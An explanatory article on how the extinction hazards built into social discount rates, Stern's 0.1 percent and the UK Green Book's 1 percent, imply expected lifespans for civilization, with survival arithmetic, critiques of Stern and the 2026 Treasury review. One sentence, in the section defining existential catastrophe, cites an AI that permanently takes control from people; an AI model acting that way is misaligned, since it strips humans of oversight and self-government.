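# How long civilization is expected to last under the extinction hazards used in discount rates

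## How an annual hazard becomes an expected lifespan

A social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a government reduces the weight of future costs and benefits when it compares them with present ones. Some of these rates include a small allowance for the chance that society ends and nobody is left to benefit. Nicholas Stern used an allowance of 0.1 percent a year in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government. The British Treasury uses 1 percent a year in the Green Book, its manual for judging public projects. Read as the yearly chance that society ends, either number is a forecast, even if it wasn't intended as one. If that chance stays constant, civilization lasts a mean of 1,000 more years at 0.1 percent and 100 more years at 1 percent.

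The arithmetic that converts a yearly chance of extinction into an expected lifespan comes first because it rests on assumptions that are easy to miss. Judging whether either lifespan is believable then requires evidence from the fossil record, history and people who study particular dangers.

### What a discount rate does

Suppose a flood barrier costs £45 million today and will prevent £100 million of damage in 30 years' time. To compare the two sums, an official multiplies the later one by a discount factor. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance that supplements the Green Book, sets the rate at 3.5 percent a year after inflation for the first 30 years. The factor for year t is therefore 1/1.035^t, which is 0.966 for year 1 and 0.356 for year 30. The £100 million counts as about £36 million today, which is less than the barrier's cost, so the barrier is not worth building by this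 comparison.

The 3.5 percent is a sum of parts. Economists call the formula the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928. With a term added for the chance that society ends, it reads:

r = δ + h + μg

Here r is the social discount rate and the other symbols stand for separate reasons to give the future less weight:

- δ is pure time preference, the discount on well-being only because it comes later. It is a moral choice, and a contested one: Ramsey thought any figure above zero "ethically indefensible".
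- h is the hazard term, which stands for the yearly probability that society ends. The Green Book writes it as L.
- μg is the growth term. The letter g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person, and μ measures how fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer. With μ = 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

HM Treasury sets δ at 0.5 percent, the hazard term at 1 percent, μ at 1 and g at 2 percent, which gives a discount rate of 3.5 percent. If it used Stern's hazard term of 0.1 percent instead, the rate would be 2.6 percent, the £100 million would have a present value of about £46 million, and the barrier would pass. The choice of hazard term can therefore change whether a project passes, even over 30 years.

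Someone who sees only the total can't tell how much of it reflects an ethical judgement and how much reflects a forecast of disaster. The Treasury partly hides this split by first adding δ and the hazard term together under a single symbol. Freeman and Groom (2026) object in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study that the Treasury commissioned, that this wrongly suggests both terms belong to one general discount on well-being.

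### Why a chance of the end acts like a discount rate

The reasoning began with individuals, when Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied a consumer who does not know how long she will live. He weighted her enjoyment at each future date by the chance that she is still alive. *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, a later paper, covers the same problem in separate periods instead of continuous time, with no discounting apart from the survival chances. Even without other discounting, the consumer behaves as if she were impatient, because she allows for the possibility that she will be dead.

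The argument carries over to a whole society in a few steps:

1. Write u(t) for society's well-being in year t if society still exists, and count zero for every year after it has ended.
2. Write S(t) for the survival probability, the chance that the end has not come by year t.
3. Expected well-being in year t is then S(t) × u(t) + (1 − S(t)) × 0, which is just S(t) × u(t).
4. Add up the years. Expected welfare is the sum of S(t) × u(t) over all t.
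5. If the yearly hazard is a constant h, then S(t) = e^(−ht), and expected welfare is the sum of e^(−ht) × u(t).

A planner who is certain that society will last forever, but who discounts well-being at the annual rate h simply because it comes later, would write down the same sum. This is the Yaari equivalence, and it is why the Ramsey rule can include both a probability and a moral preference. The terms in the rule add because the weights multiply. A benefit in year t is weighted by e^(−δt) for pure time preference, e^(−ht) for the chance that anyone is there and e^(−μgt) for growth, and the product is e^(−(δ+h+μg)t).

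The two planners agree on the sum for different reasons, which matters when somebody questions the number. Evidence such as the fossil record can count against a hazard of 0.1 percent, which is a claim about the world, but it can't refute a pure time preference of 0.1 percent.

Step 1 assigns zero value to the years after the end. This choice doesn't affect how plans rank as long as the government can't change the hazard, because any other value would add the same amount to every plan. Once a policy does change the hazard, both this value and the shortcut of folding the hazard into a discount rate matter a great deal.

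Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive the same weights differently. If M is the chance of extinction in any one period, the chance that it comes in period T is (1 − M)^T × M, because society must survive T periods and then go extinct in the next. In that history, people have enjoyed every period from 0 to T. The well-being of period t therefore counts in every history that ends in period t or later, and the probabilities of those histories add up to (1 − M)^t, which is the weight on period t. For small M, the discount rate is approximately M.

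Their model also gives each person a separate chance m of dying in each period. A wholly selfish person discounts at roughly m + M, because it makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or everyone dies. In a family line where births replace deaths, m drops out and only M remains. Freeman and Groom illustrate this with two imaginary societies of constant size and equal well-being. Everyone dies at 65 in one and at 70 in the other, and a newborn replaces each person who dies. A discount rate based on individual survival would give the future less weight in the first society, even though both have the same amount of well-being ahead of them. The hazard term can therefore only be the chance that the whole society ends.

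If population grows at rate n, as in Growiec and Prettner, a planner who adds up the well-being of everyone alive discounts at about M − n, so population growth offsets the hazard M. With a hazard of 0.1 percent and population growth of 1 percent, the weights would rise over time and the sum would grow without limit. The Green Book's version of the Ramsey rule avoids this because it uses average consumption per person.

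### Survival, mean and median

Step 5 above used the formula for S(t) without deriving it. Society exists today, so S(0) = 1. Over a very short stretch of time dt, a society that still exists has a chance h × dt of ending, so S falls by h × S × dt. A quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size shrinks exponentially:

S(t) = e^(−ht)

The mean lifespan follows from adding up survival probabilities. Each future year contributes to the expected total exactly the chance that society lives through it, so the mean is the area under the survival curve:

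mean = ∫ e^(−ht) dt, from 0 to infinity, = 1/h

The median is the time at which the end is as likely as not to have happened. Setting e^(−ht) equal to one half and solving for t gives:

median = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.69/h

The integral for the mean lifespan also gives the total weight that the hazard term puts on the future. A planner who discounts only for this hazard, and expects well-being to stay level for as long as society lasts, therefore values the whole future at 1/h years of present well-being. That is 1,000 years at the 0.1 percent rate and 100 years at the 1 percent rate.

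| | Hazard of 0.1 percent a year | Hazard of 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lifespan | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| Median lifespan | 693 years | 69 years |
| Chance of surviving 30 years | 97.0 percent | 74.1 percent |
| Chance of surviving 100 years | 90.5 percent | 36.8 percent |
| Chance of surviving 500 years | 60.7 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 36.8 percent | about 1 in 22,000 |
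| 5 percent chance of the end within | 51 years | 5 years |
| 5 percent chance of lasting beyond | about 3,000 years | about 300 years |

The chance of survival depends only on the product of the annual hazard h and the number of years t, so the columns show the same curve on different time scales. A century at 1 percent carries the same risk as a millennium at 0.1 percent. Over 1,000 years, raising the hazard tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, lowers the chance of survival from a bit better than one in three to 1 in 22,000, which is far more than a tenfold drop.

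The 30-year row is perhaps the most relevant to a working official, because that is the length of an ordinary project. If 1 percent a year is taken literally as a chance of extinction, there is a one-in-four chance that nobody will be alive when the project ends. Freeman and Groom calculate that the chance of extinction over a century is about 9.5 percent at the lower rate and 63 percent at the higher one. They call these "substantive beliefs about existential risk, not innocuous calibration details", which seems right.

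The mean formula also explains the result that gives *The Paradox of Doom* its name. Growiec and Prettner argue that people who accept a higher risk of extinction discount the future more and so have less incentive to pay for preventing it. Suppose a measure permanently cuts the yearly hazard by 0.01 percentage points. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent, the mean lifespan rises from 1,000 years to about 1,111, but if it starts at 1 percent, the mean rises only from 100 years to about 101. The paradox is weaker than it looks, though, because a measure that removes a tenth of the hazard lengthens the mean by a ninth in both cases, and a large hazard may well include more risk that is cheap to remove.

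### The spread around the mean, and why it never shrinks

A mean of 1,000 years is a poor guide to when the end would come. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, there is a 5 percent chance that society ends within 51 years and a 5 percent chance that it lasts longer than about 3,000. The standard deviation of the lifespan is as large as the mean. Society ends before the mean in 63 percent of cases, because a minority of very long survivals pulls the mean well above the median. The most likely year for the end is always the next one, since society may already have ended before any later year.

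A constant hazard is also memoryless, meaning that a society's chance of lasting another t years does not depend on how long it has already lasted. For a society that has lasted s years, that chance is S(s + t)/S(s) = e^(−ht), whatever the value of s. Human lives differ, since a ninety-year-old can expect far fewer further years than a newborn. Under a constant annual hazard of 0.1 percent, a civilization that survived another 5,000 years (a chance of about 1 in 150) would still have an expected 1,000 years left.

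At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, civilization's expected remaining lifespan is 1,000 years, however long it has already survived. An estimate made in 2006 therefore gives an expected end date of 3006, and one made in 2026 gives 3026. Because the hazard is assumed to be fixed and known, the twenty years of survival in between give no reason to revise it.

The exponential shortcut depends on strong assumptions. Freeman and Groom point out that the hazard must be constant, memoryless and beyond the reach of policy, and they would rather model it directly if any of these conditions fails. If the hazard changes over time, or if nobody knows its size, the expected lifespan can be very different from 1/h.

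### Counting in whole years

Official guidance counts in whole years, which changes the results slightly. If M is the chance that society ends in any one year, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − M)^t. At 1 percent, the chance of surviving a century is 36.6 percent instead of 36.8, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000 instead of 1 in 22,000. At 0.1 percent, the chance of surviving a century is 90.5 percent either way. The mean lifespan is still 1/M years if it includes the year in which society ends, and one year less if it includes only completed years.

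The Green Book's discount factor takes another form, dividing by one plus the rate for each year. With a 1 percent hazard as the only term, this gives a survival probability of (1/1.01)^100, or 37.0 percent, after a century. The differences between these forms are tiny compared with the uncertainty about whether the hazard is 0.1 or 1 percent.

### From a stated probability back to a yearly hazard

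Experts seldom state a yearly hazard. They are more likely to give a chance of disaster by some date, and turning the survival formula round makes such a statement comparable with a discount rate:

h = −ln S(T) / T

S(T) is the probability of surviving a period of T years. The result is the implied annual hazard, the constant yearly rate that would reproduce the stated probability.

If a hypothetical panel puts the chance of extinction within 80 years at 20 percent, the chance of survival is 0.8. The negative natural logarithm of 0.8 is 0.223, and dividing that by 80 gives an annual hazard of 0.0028, or 0.28 percent. This implies a mean lifespan of about 360 years and a median of about 250, which puts the panel between Stern and the Green Book. Simply dividing 20 percent by 80 gives 0.25 percent, which is close enough for most purposes, but this shortcut is inaccurate for large probabilities.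 For a 90 percent chance of extinction, it gives an annual hazard of 1.1 percent and a mean lifespan of 89 years, while the correct figures are 2.9 percent and 35 years.

The conversion is a safe way to put different statements into one unit, but the resulting lifespan needs more care because the panel gave no estimate beyond year 80. Its members might believe that nearly all the danger falls in the next two decades and that anyone who survives them is safe for a very long time. Their 20 percent would still convert to 0.28 percent a year, but the mean lifespan of 360 years would misstate their view.

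### Which event the lifespan refers to

These figures can't be interpreted without knowing which event they refer to. "The end of society" can mean at least three different things, and writers on the subject don't always say when they switch from one to another.

Extinction is the death of every human being. Collapse is the breakdown of a state or civilization that leaves survivors. A global catastrophe kills a large specified share of humanity, often 10 percent, whether or not it leads to extinction. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other irreversible loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Growiec and Prettner, who take this broader concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, give the example of an artificial intelligence that leaves people alive but permanently takes control from them.

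A mean lifespan has a different meaning for extinction than for collapse. Extinction can happen only once, but many states can collapse, repeatedly, and people can rebuild, so a mean of 100 years until collapse is the average wait for the next one and doesn't limit how long humanity lasts. Every extinction also passes the 10 percent threshold for a global catastrophe, so the hazard of extinction can't exceed the hazard of global catastrophe. If global catastrophes had a constant hazard of 1 percent a year and one in ten killed everybody, the mean wait would be 100 years for the first catastrophe and 1,000 years for extinction. With those invented numbers, both hazards used in discount rates would be correct, 1 percent a year for global catastrophe and 0.1 percent for extinction.

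The choice of event also decides whether the hazard belongs in the discount rate at all. The Yaari equivalence holds only for an event that leaves no well-being to count. Freeman and Groom observe that most catastrophes that matter for public projects cause large losses but leave survivors, and that such events can lower the discount rate rather than raise it. With μ = 1, a disaster that halves everyone's consumption doubles the value of an extra pound to survivors. A 10 percent chance of such a disaster before some date raises the weight on a benefit at that date to 1.1 times what it would have been, provided the project still delivers, while a 10 percent chance of extinction cuts it to 0.9 times. A government that expects such disasters has a reason to save more for the survivors, but a positive hazard term in its discount rate would lead it to save less.

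HM Treasury describes its 1 percent as an allowance for unpredictable risks, such as disruption from natural disasters, plus a small premium because a project's benefits tend to rise and fall with national income. Humanity would survive most such disruptions. The table above gives a lifespan of 100 years because it treats the Green Book's entire 1 percent as if it were an extinction hazard.

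## The Stern Review's 0.1 percent

The Stern Review uses 0.1 percent a year as the chance that humanity dies out, so the figure directly implies a mean lifespan of 1,000 years. The choice is explained in a technical annex to the second chapter, which deals with the ethics of comparing people who live at different times. The annex gives a good case for including a hazard term but very little for setting it at 0.1 percent.

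### Why the Review kept a hazard term

Stern's team start from the view that a person's well-being matters equally whenever she is born. Any positive rate of pure time preference conflicts with this, even one that sounds small. In *Discounting climate change*, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta (2008) considers the 2 percent a year that economists routinely assume, which gives the next generation, 35 years from now, half the weight of the present one. He finds this hard to justify.

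Stern defended the position again in his Ely Lecture to the American Economic Association, citing Frank Ramsey, Arthur Pigou, Roy Harrod, Robert Solow, James Mirrlees and Amartya Sen, according to extracts in a blog post, *Stern's Ely Lecture on Climate Change and Discounting* (2008). He said he had heard only one ethical argument for pure time preference with "some traction", which was that people feel more for their family or clan than for strangers, and that this might extend to people distant in time. The Review's 0.1 percent includes no allowance for that feeling.

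Even if all generations are treated equally, there is still a reason to discount, because future generations may not exist. In the annex, Stern's team model the end of humanity as the first event in a Poisson process, the standard model for accidents that happen at random but at a constant average rate. This gives the constant hazard that the Yaari equivalence requires. Dasgupta also identifies Yaari's argument as the Review's justification for its figure.

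He describes another way to derive the same weights, based on a thought experiment by the economist John Harsanyi. Someone must choose a policy without knowing which generation she will belong to, and she assumes an equal chance of belonging to any of them. If humanity faces a constant extinction hazard, she discounts later well-being at a rate equal to that hazard. Discounting for extinction risk is therefore compatible with complete impartiality between generations.

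Stern's team write their hazard as δ, the symbol most economists use for pure time preference, and this has caused some confusion. They set pure time preference to zero, so all of their δ is the h in the Ramsey rule above. Many critics nevertheless read δ as a measure of how much Stern cared about the future.

The annex's standard example of a cause of extinction is a devastating meteorite. The Stern Review also mentions nuclear war and an outbreak of disease, but mainly as events that would kill a large part of humanity and leave survivors, so they don't fit the formula neatly. It doesn't say how much each cause contributes to the 0.1 percent. The figure covers all causes of extinction except climate change, which is left out because the policies under study would alter that danger.

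A single public project can fail for ordinary reasons while humanity carries on. The Stern Review accepts that a higher rate may suit such a project and cites the Green Book as an example.

### The table of survival probabilities

To show what different rates mean as hazards, the annex includes a table of the chance that humanity survives 10 years and 100 years. In percentages, it reads:

| Annual rate | Chance of surviving 10 years | Chance of surviving 100 years |
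|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 99.0 | 90.5 |
| 0.5 percent | 95.1 | 60.7 |
| 1.0 percent | 90.5 | 36.8 |
| 1.5 percent | 86.1 | 22.3 |

Stern's team use the table mainly to argue against high rates. If the risk of extinction were 1.5 percent a year, humanity would have a 14 percent chance of dying out within a decade and a 78 percent chance within a century, which they consider far too high to be believable. An economist who wants to discount well-being at 1.5 percent therefore can't justify most of that rate by the risk of extinction, and has to defend it as a preference for people who live earlier.

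The Stern Review then concedes that its own rate also looks high, because it would be remarkable for humanity to have lasted this long if a risk of nearly 10 percent a century had applied in the past. A constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives a survival chance of about 1 in 22,000 over the roughly 10,000 years since farming began.

A defender could reply that humanity's long survival is evidence only against dangers that existed all along. Nuclear war has been possible for less than a century, so most of a 0.1 percent hazard might be new. The annex doesn't separate old dangers from new ones, so readers can't use it to judge this reply. The Stern Review uses 0.1 percent and argues that the case for anything higher is weak, so by its own reasoning the figure is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

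### Whether anything lies behind the number

The 0.1 percent is a judgement. Stern's team did not derive it from a count of past impacts, a model of nuclear war or a survey of specialists. Every entry in the table follows from the formula once somebody has picked a rate, so the table is not evidence for any of the rates. Readers can use it to help rule out 1.5 percent, because the result is hard to believe, but not to choose between 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 percent.

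The one background paper that the annex cites next to its choice of rate is *Discounting climate change damages* (Hepburn, 2006), a working note prepared for the Review. Cameron Hepburn wrote it as a basic overview of discounting. He defines the social discount rate, then discusses uncertainty about future economic conditions, differences in people's time preferences and fairness between generations. These topics affect how a hazard enters an appraisal, but none of them is the likelihood of extinction.

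After the first weeks of reactions, Stern's team added a postscript, with its own technical annex, that tests how the estimated cost of climate change responds to other values of the ethical parameters. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, calls this exercise "halfhearted" and thinks it shows the opposite of the robustness that Stern's team claimed. Whoever is right, a sensitivity test can only show how much a result depends on the hazard value, and gives no evidence about which value is more probable.

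### How much depends on it

For a loss one century away, surprisingly little depends on the exact hazard. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, boils the Review down to a single exchange. The world gives up 1 percent of its income now and avoids losing 5 percent of its income a century from now. The ratio of benefits to costs is

5 × e^(−100(r − g))

with r and g as in the Ramsey rule. Growth enters because 5 percent of a richer world's income is a larger sum.

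Stern sets the multiplier on growth in that rule, μ (η in his critics' notation), at 1. Growth then raises r by exactly g, so r − g is just the hazard. The ratio becomes 5 × e^(−100h), or five times the chance that humanity survives the century. With a hazard of 0.1 percent, the ratio is 4.5. Weitzman points out that Stern could have made his task easier by rounding the hazard down to zero, which would have given a ratio of 5.

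Under the same formula, even the Green Book's hazard of 1 percent a year leaves a ratio of 1.8, so the exchange is still worth making. It stops being worth making only if the hazard exceeds 1.6 percent a year, which would give humanity less than a one-in-five chance of surviving the century. Weitzman instead gets a ratio of about one tenth by setting pure time preference at 2 percent, growth at 2 percent and μ at 2, for a discount rate of 6 percent.

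The hazard matters far more over longer horizons. In the simple growth model that Dasgupta studies, with μ = 1, a best plan exists only if δ is above zero, so the hazard cannot be rounded to zero. If δ is zero, the formula for the saving rate gives 100 percent of wealth, so nobody ever consumes anything. Even a small chance of extinction prevents this, because it is a reason not to postpone all consumption.

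Suppose climate change reduces income by the same percentage every year for as long as humanity exists, and μ is 1. With an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year, about 82 percent of the total loss of well-being occurs more than 200 years from now. With a hazard of 1 percent, the share is about 14 percent. The distant future's share of the total loss therefore depends heavily on the hazard rate, for which the annex has no data.

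### What the critics objected to

Most of the famous criticism of Stern's discount rate leaves the extinction hazard alone. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, a response written within weeks of the Review's publication, has "little problem" with 0.1 percent. He objects to setting μ at 1, and he makes the point with a test of how much a society ought to save. In his model the right share of output to save is

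(r − δ) / (μr)

where r is now the return on investment. With a return of 4 percent, δ at 0.1 percent and μ at 1, people should save 97.5 percent of their income for the sake of descendants who will be much richer. The actual British figure at the time was about 15 percent.

Raising δ would lower the saving rate, but choosing δ for that purpose is not a way to estimate the probability of extinction. A saving rate of 15 percent would require a δ of 3.4 percent a year, and if all of that were extinction hazard, humanity's mean lifespan would be about 29 years. Kenneth Arrow had earlier suggested a rate of about 1 percent, partly to avoid absurdly high saving, and Stern's team dismissed that approach in the annex as ad hoc. Dasgupta prefers to raise μ, which cuts the saving rate to 49 percent at μ = 2 and 32 percent at μ = 3. Stern later complained that the 97 percent result comes from a very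 artificial model. Dasgupta agreed that the model was artificial but replied that one can see which parameter determines the result only in simple models. Dasgupta's argument seems stronger, but the exchange gives no reason to change the hazard.

Dasgupta charges Stern with inconsistency for taking μ from studies of consumer behavior but δ from moral philosophers, a mixture he calls "neither good economics nor good philosophy". Weitzman similarly describes Stern's near-zero rate as a "decidedly minority paternalistic view", which a handful of distinguished economists share. He would rather infer society's preference from what people save and invest.

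This objection to setting pure time preference at zero deserves an answer, and the two camps have never really settled it. It is much weaker against the hazard term, which is a probability rather than a preference. People's saving reflects impatience and the chance of their own death as well as any fear of extinction, and even a perfect measurement of how much savers discount the future would not show how likely a meteorite strike or a nuclear war is.

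In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), the Yale economist William Nordhaus finds that the Review's call for immediate emissions cuts depends decisively on a near-zero discount rate. Nordhaus, who built the best-known rival climate model, chooses his parameters to match market interest rates and observed saving. Dasgupta reports that Nordhaus's δ started at 3 percent a year and fell to about 1 percent over 300 years. Putting Stern's 0.1 percent into Nordhaus's model raised its initial carbon price from about $13 to about $150 a ton.

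Nordhaus's δ of 3 percent describes how people trade present against future consumption. His method of choosing it involves no forecast of extinction, so the comparison is not a dispute over those odds. As a constant annual hazard, 3 percent would leave humanity a 5 percent chance of surviving the century. The carbon price rises because the preference for present consumption is removed, and the remaining 0.1 percent has little to do with the increase.

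A respondent to a British survey in 2026 complained more bluntly that the number seemed "pulled out of thin air". That is close to fair as a description of where 0.1 percent came from, but too harsh on the decision to include a hazard at all, which Stern's team argued for carefully. Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007), a group that includes Stern, reply to critics of the Review that reasonable people can differ about ethics but that "any old assumption" won't do, and they ask for reason and evidence. The case against pure time preference rests on reasons that readers can assess. But the probability of extinction is a factual matter, so by their standard it needed evidence, which the Review did not supply.

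### Garnaut's half-sized figure and the expert surveys

Like Stern, Ross Garnaut, who led Australia's 2008 climate change review, rejected pure time preference but kept a small allowance for extinction. He set it at 0.05 percent a year, half Stern's rate. If that hazard stays constant, it implies a mean lifespan of 2,000 years and a 4.9 percent chance of extinction within a century. With growth of 1.3 percent, Garnaut's discount rate was 1.35 percent with μ at 1 and 2.65 percent with μ at 2.

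Halving the hazard added a thousand years to humanity's expected future but lowered the discount rate by only 0.05 percentage points. With the same growth and μ at 1, the rate fell from Stern's 1.4 percent to 1.35 percent, which raises the present value of a loss a century away by about 5 percent. Garnaut's choice between two values of μ changed the rate by 26 times as much. Other uncertainties have a much larger effect over the coming century, which may be why neither review put much effort into measuring the hazard.

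William Cline had already used a δ of zero in his 1992 book on the economics of global warming, and both Dasgupta and Weitzman treat his work as a forerunner of Stern's. Cline could omit the hazard more easily because he set μ at 1.5, and in Dasgupta's model a best plan exists at zero δ whenever μ is above 1. As a forecast, a hazard of zero means that humanity lasts forever, which Dasgupta rules out in a footnote: "we know Humanity will not survive forever". Cline's zero is better understood as a simplification than as a belief about extinction.

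Surveys show that specialists disagree widely about δ as a whole. *Discounting Disentangled* (2018) reports a survey by Moritz Drupp, Frikk Nesje, Freeman and Groom, who asked economists who had published on discounting for their preferred rate of pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent. Nesje and the same co-authors later put similar questions to philosophers in *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons* (2023). Some respondents in these surveys cited the risk of extinction as a reason for a rate above zero.

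The economists' median can't be converted into a lifespan for civilization, because the question asked for a rate of pure time preference. The median therefore combines answers based on extinction risk, such as 0.1 percent, with answers based on human impatience, such as 2 percent. Treated as an extinction hazard, the median of half a percent a year would mean a 39 percent chance of extinction within a century, as the second row of Stern's table shows, and the typical respondent is unlikely to have believed that. Those who did have extinction in mind were mostly specialists in discounting, with no particular knowledge of asteroids, epidemics or nuclear weapons.

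## The UK Green Book's 1 percent

HM Treasury has kept its hazard term at 1 percent a year since 2003 but has changed its explanation of what the 1 percent represents. The original definition covered the ruin of a single project as well as the ruin of society. Most of the research behind the number instead measured how often individual people die.

### How the definition changed

Until 2003, British officials discounted most public projects at 6 percent a year. The 2003 edition of the Green Book lowered the rate to 3.5 percent and derived it from the Ramsey rule, including a term, L, of about 1 percent for catastrophe risk.

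The Treasury defined L as the likelihood of an event so devastating that it eliminates a project's returns, or at least changes them radically and unpredictably. Its examples were major wars, natural disasters and new technology that makes a project obsolete early. A war or a natural disaster could conceivably kill everyone, though most leave survivors. Obsolescence can eliminate a project's returns without killing anyone, and if passengers abandon a tram line for something better, society is probably better off.

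The survival formula still applies under this definition, but the mean of 100 years now describes how long a project's benefits last, a much less alarming claim. A century seems reasonable for a reservoir but far too long for a computer system, so any single figure would be wrong for many projects.

In the 2018 edition, the Treasury kept the 1 percent but described it as an allowance for catastrophic and systemic risk. Systemic risk, which economists more often call systematic risk, is the tendency of a project's benefits to rise and fall with national income. It is not a hazard, because it matters even if nothing comes to an end. Adding it should have raised the total, unless the Treasury thought catastrophes had become less likely or the old figure had been too high.

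By February 2026, the explanation in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* was down to two sentences, which gave natural disasters as the only example and called the premium for systemic risk "small". Freeman and Groom, who reviewed the rate for the Treasury that year, say that L contains existential risk, mortality risk and the risk of obsolescence, "each in unspecified quantities". Without those quantities, nobody outside the Treasury, and probably nobody inside it, could have worked out how much of the 1 percent was for extinction.

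The ambiguity has practical consequences, especially in health. Officials discount health benefits at 1.5 percent because the Treasury leaves out the growth term, arguing that a year of healthy life doesn't lose value as people get richer. L makes up 1 percentage point of that rate. A year of life saved 50 years from now counts for 47 percent of a year saved today. If L were Stern's 0.1 percent, it would count for 74 percent.

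### The four sources

The 2003 edition cited four estimates of L, all between 1.0 and 1.2 percent. Only one of them concerned the end of humanity.

The 1 percent estimate came from David Newbery, a Cambridge economist who wrote a paper on long-term discount rates for the Forestry Commission in 1992. Foresters have to plan far ahead because a tree planted now may not be worth felling for half a century. Economists who later cited Newbery's figure described it as the perceived risk of the end of mankind.

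Newbery may have guessed that humanity had about 100 years left and divided one by a hundred, or may have directly guessed a chance of one in a hundred each year. The round number and the description are consistent with both. With a constant hazard, "about a century left" and "1 percent a year" are the same guess in different units, so neither can support the other. The word "perceived" matters more than which guess came first. A perceived risk is what people fear, which could explain how much they save without being anywhere near the true chance of extinction.

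The other three sources used death rates:

- Erhun Kula, in a 1987 comparison of Britain, the United States and Canada, took the share of the British population that died in 1975, which was 1.18 percent.
- David Pearce and David Ulph used the same kind of figure in a 1995 working paper on a discount rate for the United Kingdom.
- The consultancy Oxera did so again in 2002, in a report for government departments on long-term discounting.

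These authors could arrive at a number near 1 percent from a population count and a register of deaths, without a view on nuclear war or asteroids. In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization even odds of surviving the century. His estimate would have been a more relevant source for L, but the Treasury did not rely on it.

### Why a death rate says nothing about extinction

In a population whose size and age mix stay the same, the yearly death rate is one divided by the average lifespan. If people live to 80 on average, 1.25 percent of them die each year. Kula's 1.18 percent corresponds to about 85 years. The Green Book's 1 percent converts to 100 years, which is close to a human lifespan because three of the four sources measured the death rates of individual people.

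Deaths don't shorten a society's future as long as births replace them, so a country that will last another million years can have the same death rate today as one that an asteroid will destroy next week.

Ordinary deaths also cannot end a society by happening together by chance. On an island of 100 people, each with an independent 1.18 percent chance of dying in a given year, the chance that everyone dies in the same year is 0.0118^100, which is less than 1 in 10^192. Extinction requires a common cause that reaches everyone, and statistics on individual deaths in normal years contain almost no information about common causes.

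The death rate also changes for reasons unrelated to danger. If a country has few children for several decades, its population ages and a larger share of its people die each year. Anyone who treated the death rate as a measure of the hazard to society would wrongly conclude that civilization had become more fragile.

The case for using death rates in a discount rate rests on preferences. People care less about a benefit they may not live to enjoy, as Yaari's consumer does, and a government that wants to follow its citizens' wishes might discount for the same reason. But the national average is a poor guide to any one person's risk, which is far below 1 percent at age 20 and far above it at 85. A bigger problem is that the calculation leaves out the wishes of the citizens of 2080, who will want the flood barrier just as much. Freeman and Groom recommend leaving individual mortality out of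 the social discount rate.

In health appraisals, a mortality-based L could also count the same deaths twice. An official who estimates the benefits of a cancer screening program already allows for patients who will die of something else before they gain from it. Discounting those benefits at a rate that includes the national death rate reduces them for the same deaths again.

### Why a disaster with survivors lowers the rate

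Even if L covered only real catastrophes, it would still be unclear whether it should raise or lower the discount rate, because a disaster that leaves people alive but poorer usually lowers the rate, by an amount that depends on the size of the loss.

Suppose there is a chance p each year of a disaster that permanently cuts everyone's consumption by a share b, and consider a project that will certainly pay out one pound. The effect on that pound's weight takes four steps to derive:

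1. With probability 1 − p there is no disaster this year, and the pound keeps the weight that pure time preference and growth give it. Call that weight 1.
2. With probability p the disaster happens and consumption falls to (1 − b) of what it would have been. The value of an extra pound rises by the factor (1 − b)^(−μ), because poorer people gain more from it.
3. The expected weight is 1 − p + p(1 − b)^(−μ). This is greater than 1, so the discount rate falls by about p × [(1 − b)^(−μ) − 1].
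4. With extinction, the second possibility contributes nothing. The expected weight is 1 − p, and the discount rate rises by about p.

The table applies this to events with a 1 percent annual chance, using the μ of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend.

| Event with a 1 percent yearly chance | Change in the discount rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Consumption falls by 10 percent | −0.14 |
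| Consumption falls by 30 percent | −0.56 |
| Consumption falls by 50 percent | −1.38 |
| Consumption falls by 90 percent | −16.8 |
| Extinction | +1.0 |

Disasters that leave survivors lower the discount rate, and worse ones lower it further, but extinction raises it. The 90 percent row is too uncertain to guide policy, since it depends on how much an extra pound is worth to people in extreme poverty, which nobody knows. But the pattern is a serious problem for a term like L, which adds natural disasters and extinction together as if both moved the rate in the same direction.

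Part of the fall in the rate comes from lower average growth. Here g is growth in years without a disaster, so disasters bring average growth below g. This effect accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the 30 percent row. The rest comes from precaution, the same motive that leads a household with an insecure income to save more than one with a safe income.

The result also depends on the project surviving. If the disaster destroys the project's returns, the discount rate for that project rises by p, just as it does for extinction. The 2003 definition relies on this reasoning, which is sound for such projects. Deaths can also raise the rate. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the population and left the survivors no poorer would take away a tenth of a clinic's future patients. A 1 percent yearly chance of such a pandemic would raise the clinic's discount rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

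An official who wants to allow for catastrophe has to know how many people die, how poor the survivors are and whether the project still works, and a single number can't represent all three.

### What the 2026 review recommended

In December 2025 the Treasury asked Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter to review the discount rate. One question in the terms of reference, which they reprint in their technical annexes, was whether L still accounts correctly for "catastrophic" and "systemic" risk. In June 2026 Freeman and Groom recommended that the Treasury keep the 1 percent but change the justification for it.

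Their starting point is that a discount rate should reflect only two things, how far away a benefit is and how risky it is. Freeman and Groom first work out a rate for a benefit that is certain to arrive:

r = δ + μg + R

The new term R adjusts for rare disasters that leave survivors, and it is negative for the reasons above. They set δ at 0.5 percent, μ at 1.25, g at 1.5 percent and R at −0.5 percent, which gives a rate of 1.875 percent. They round this up to 2 percent after comparing it with the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, a survey of stakeholders and the practice of other countries. Adding L, a premium for the risk of an average project, brings the rate to 3 percent.

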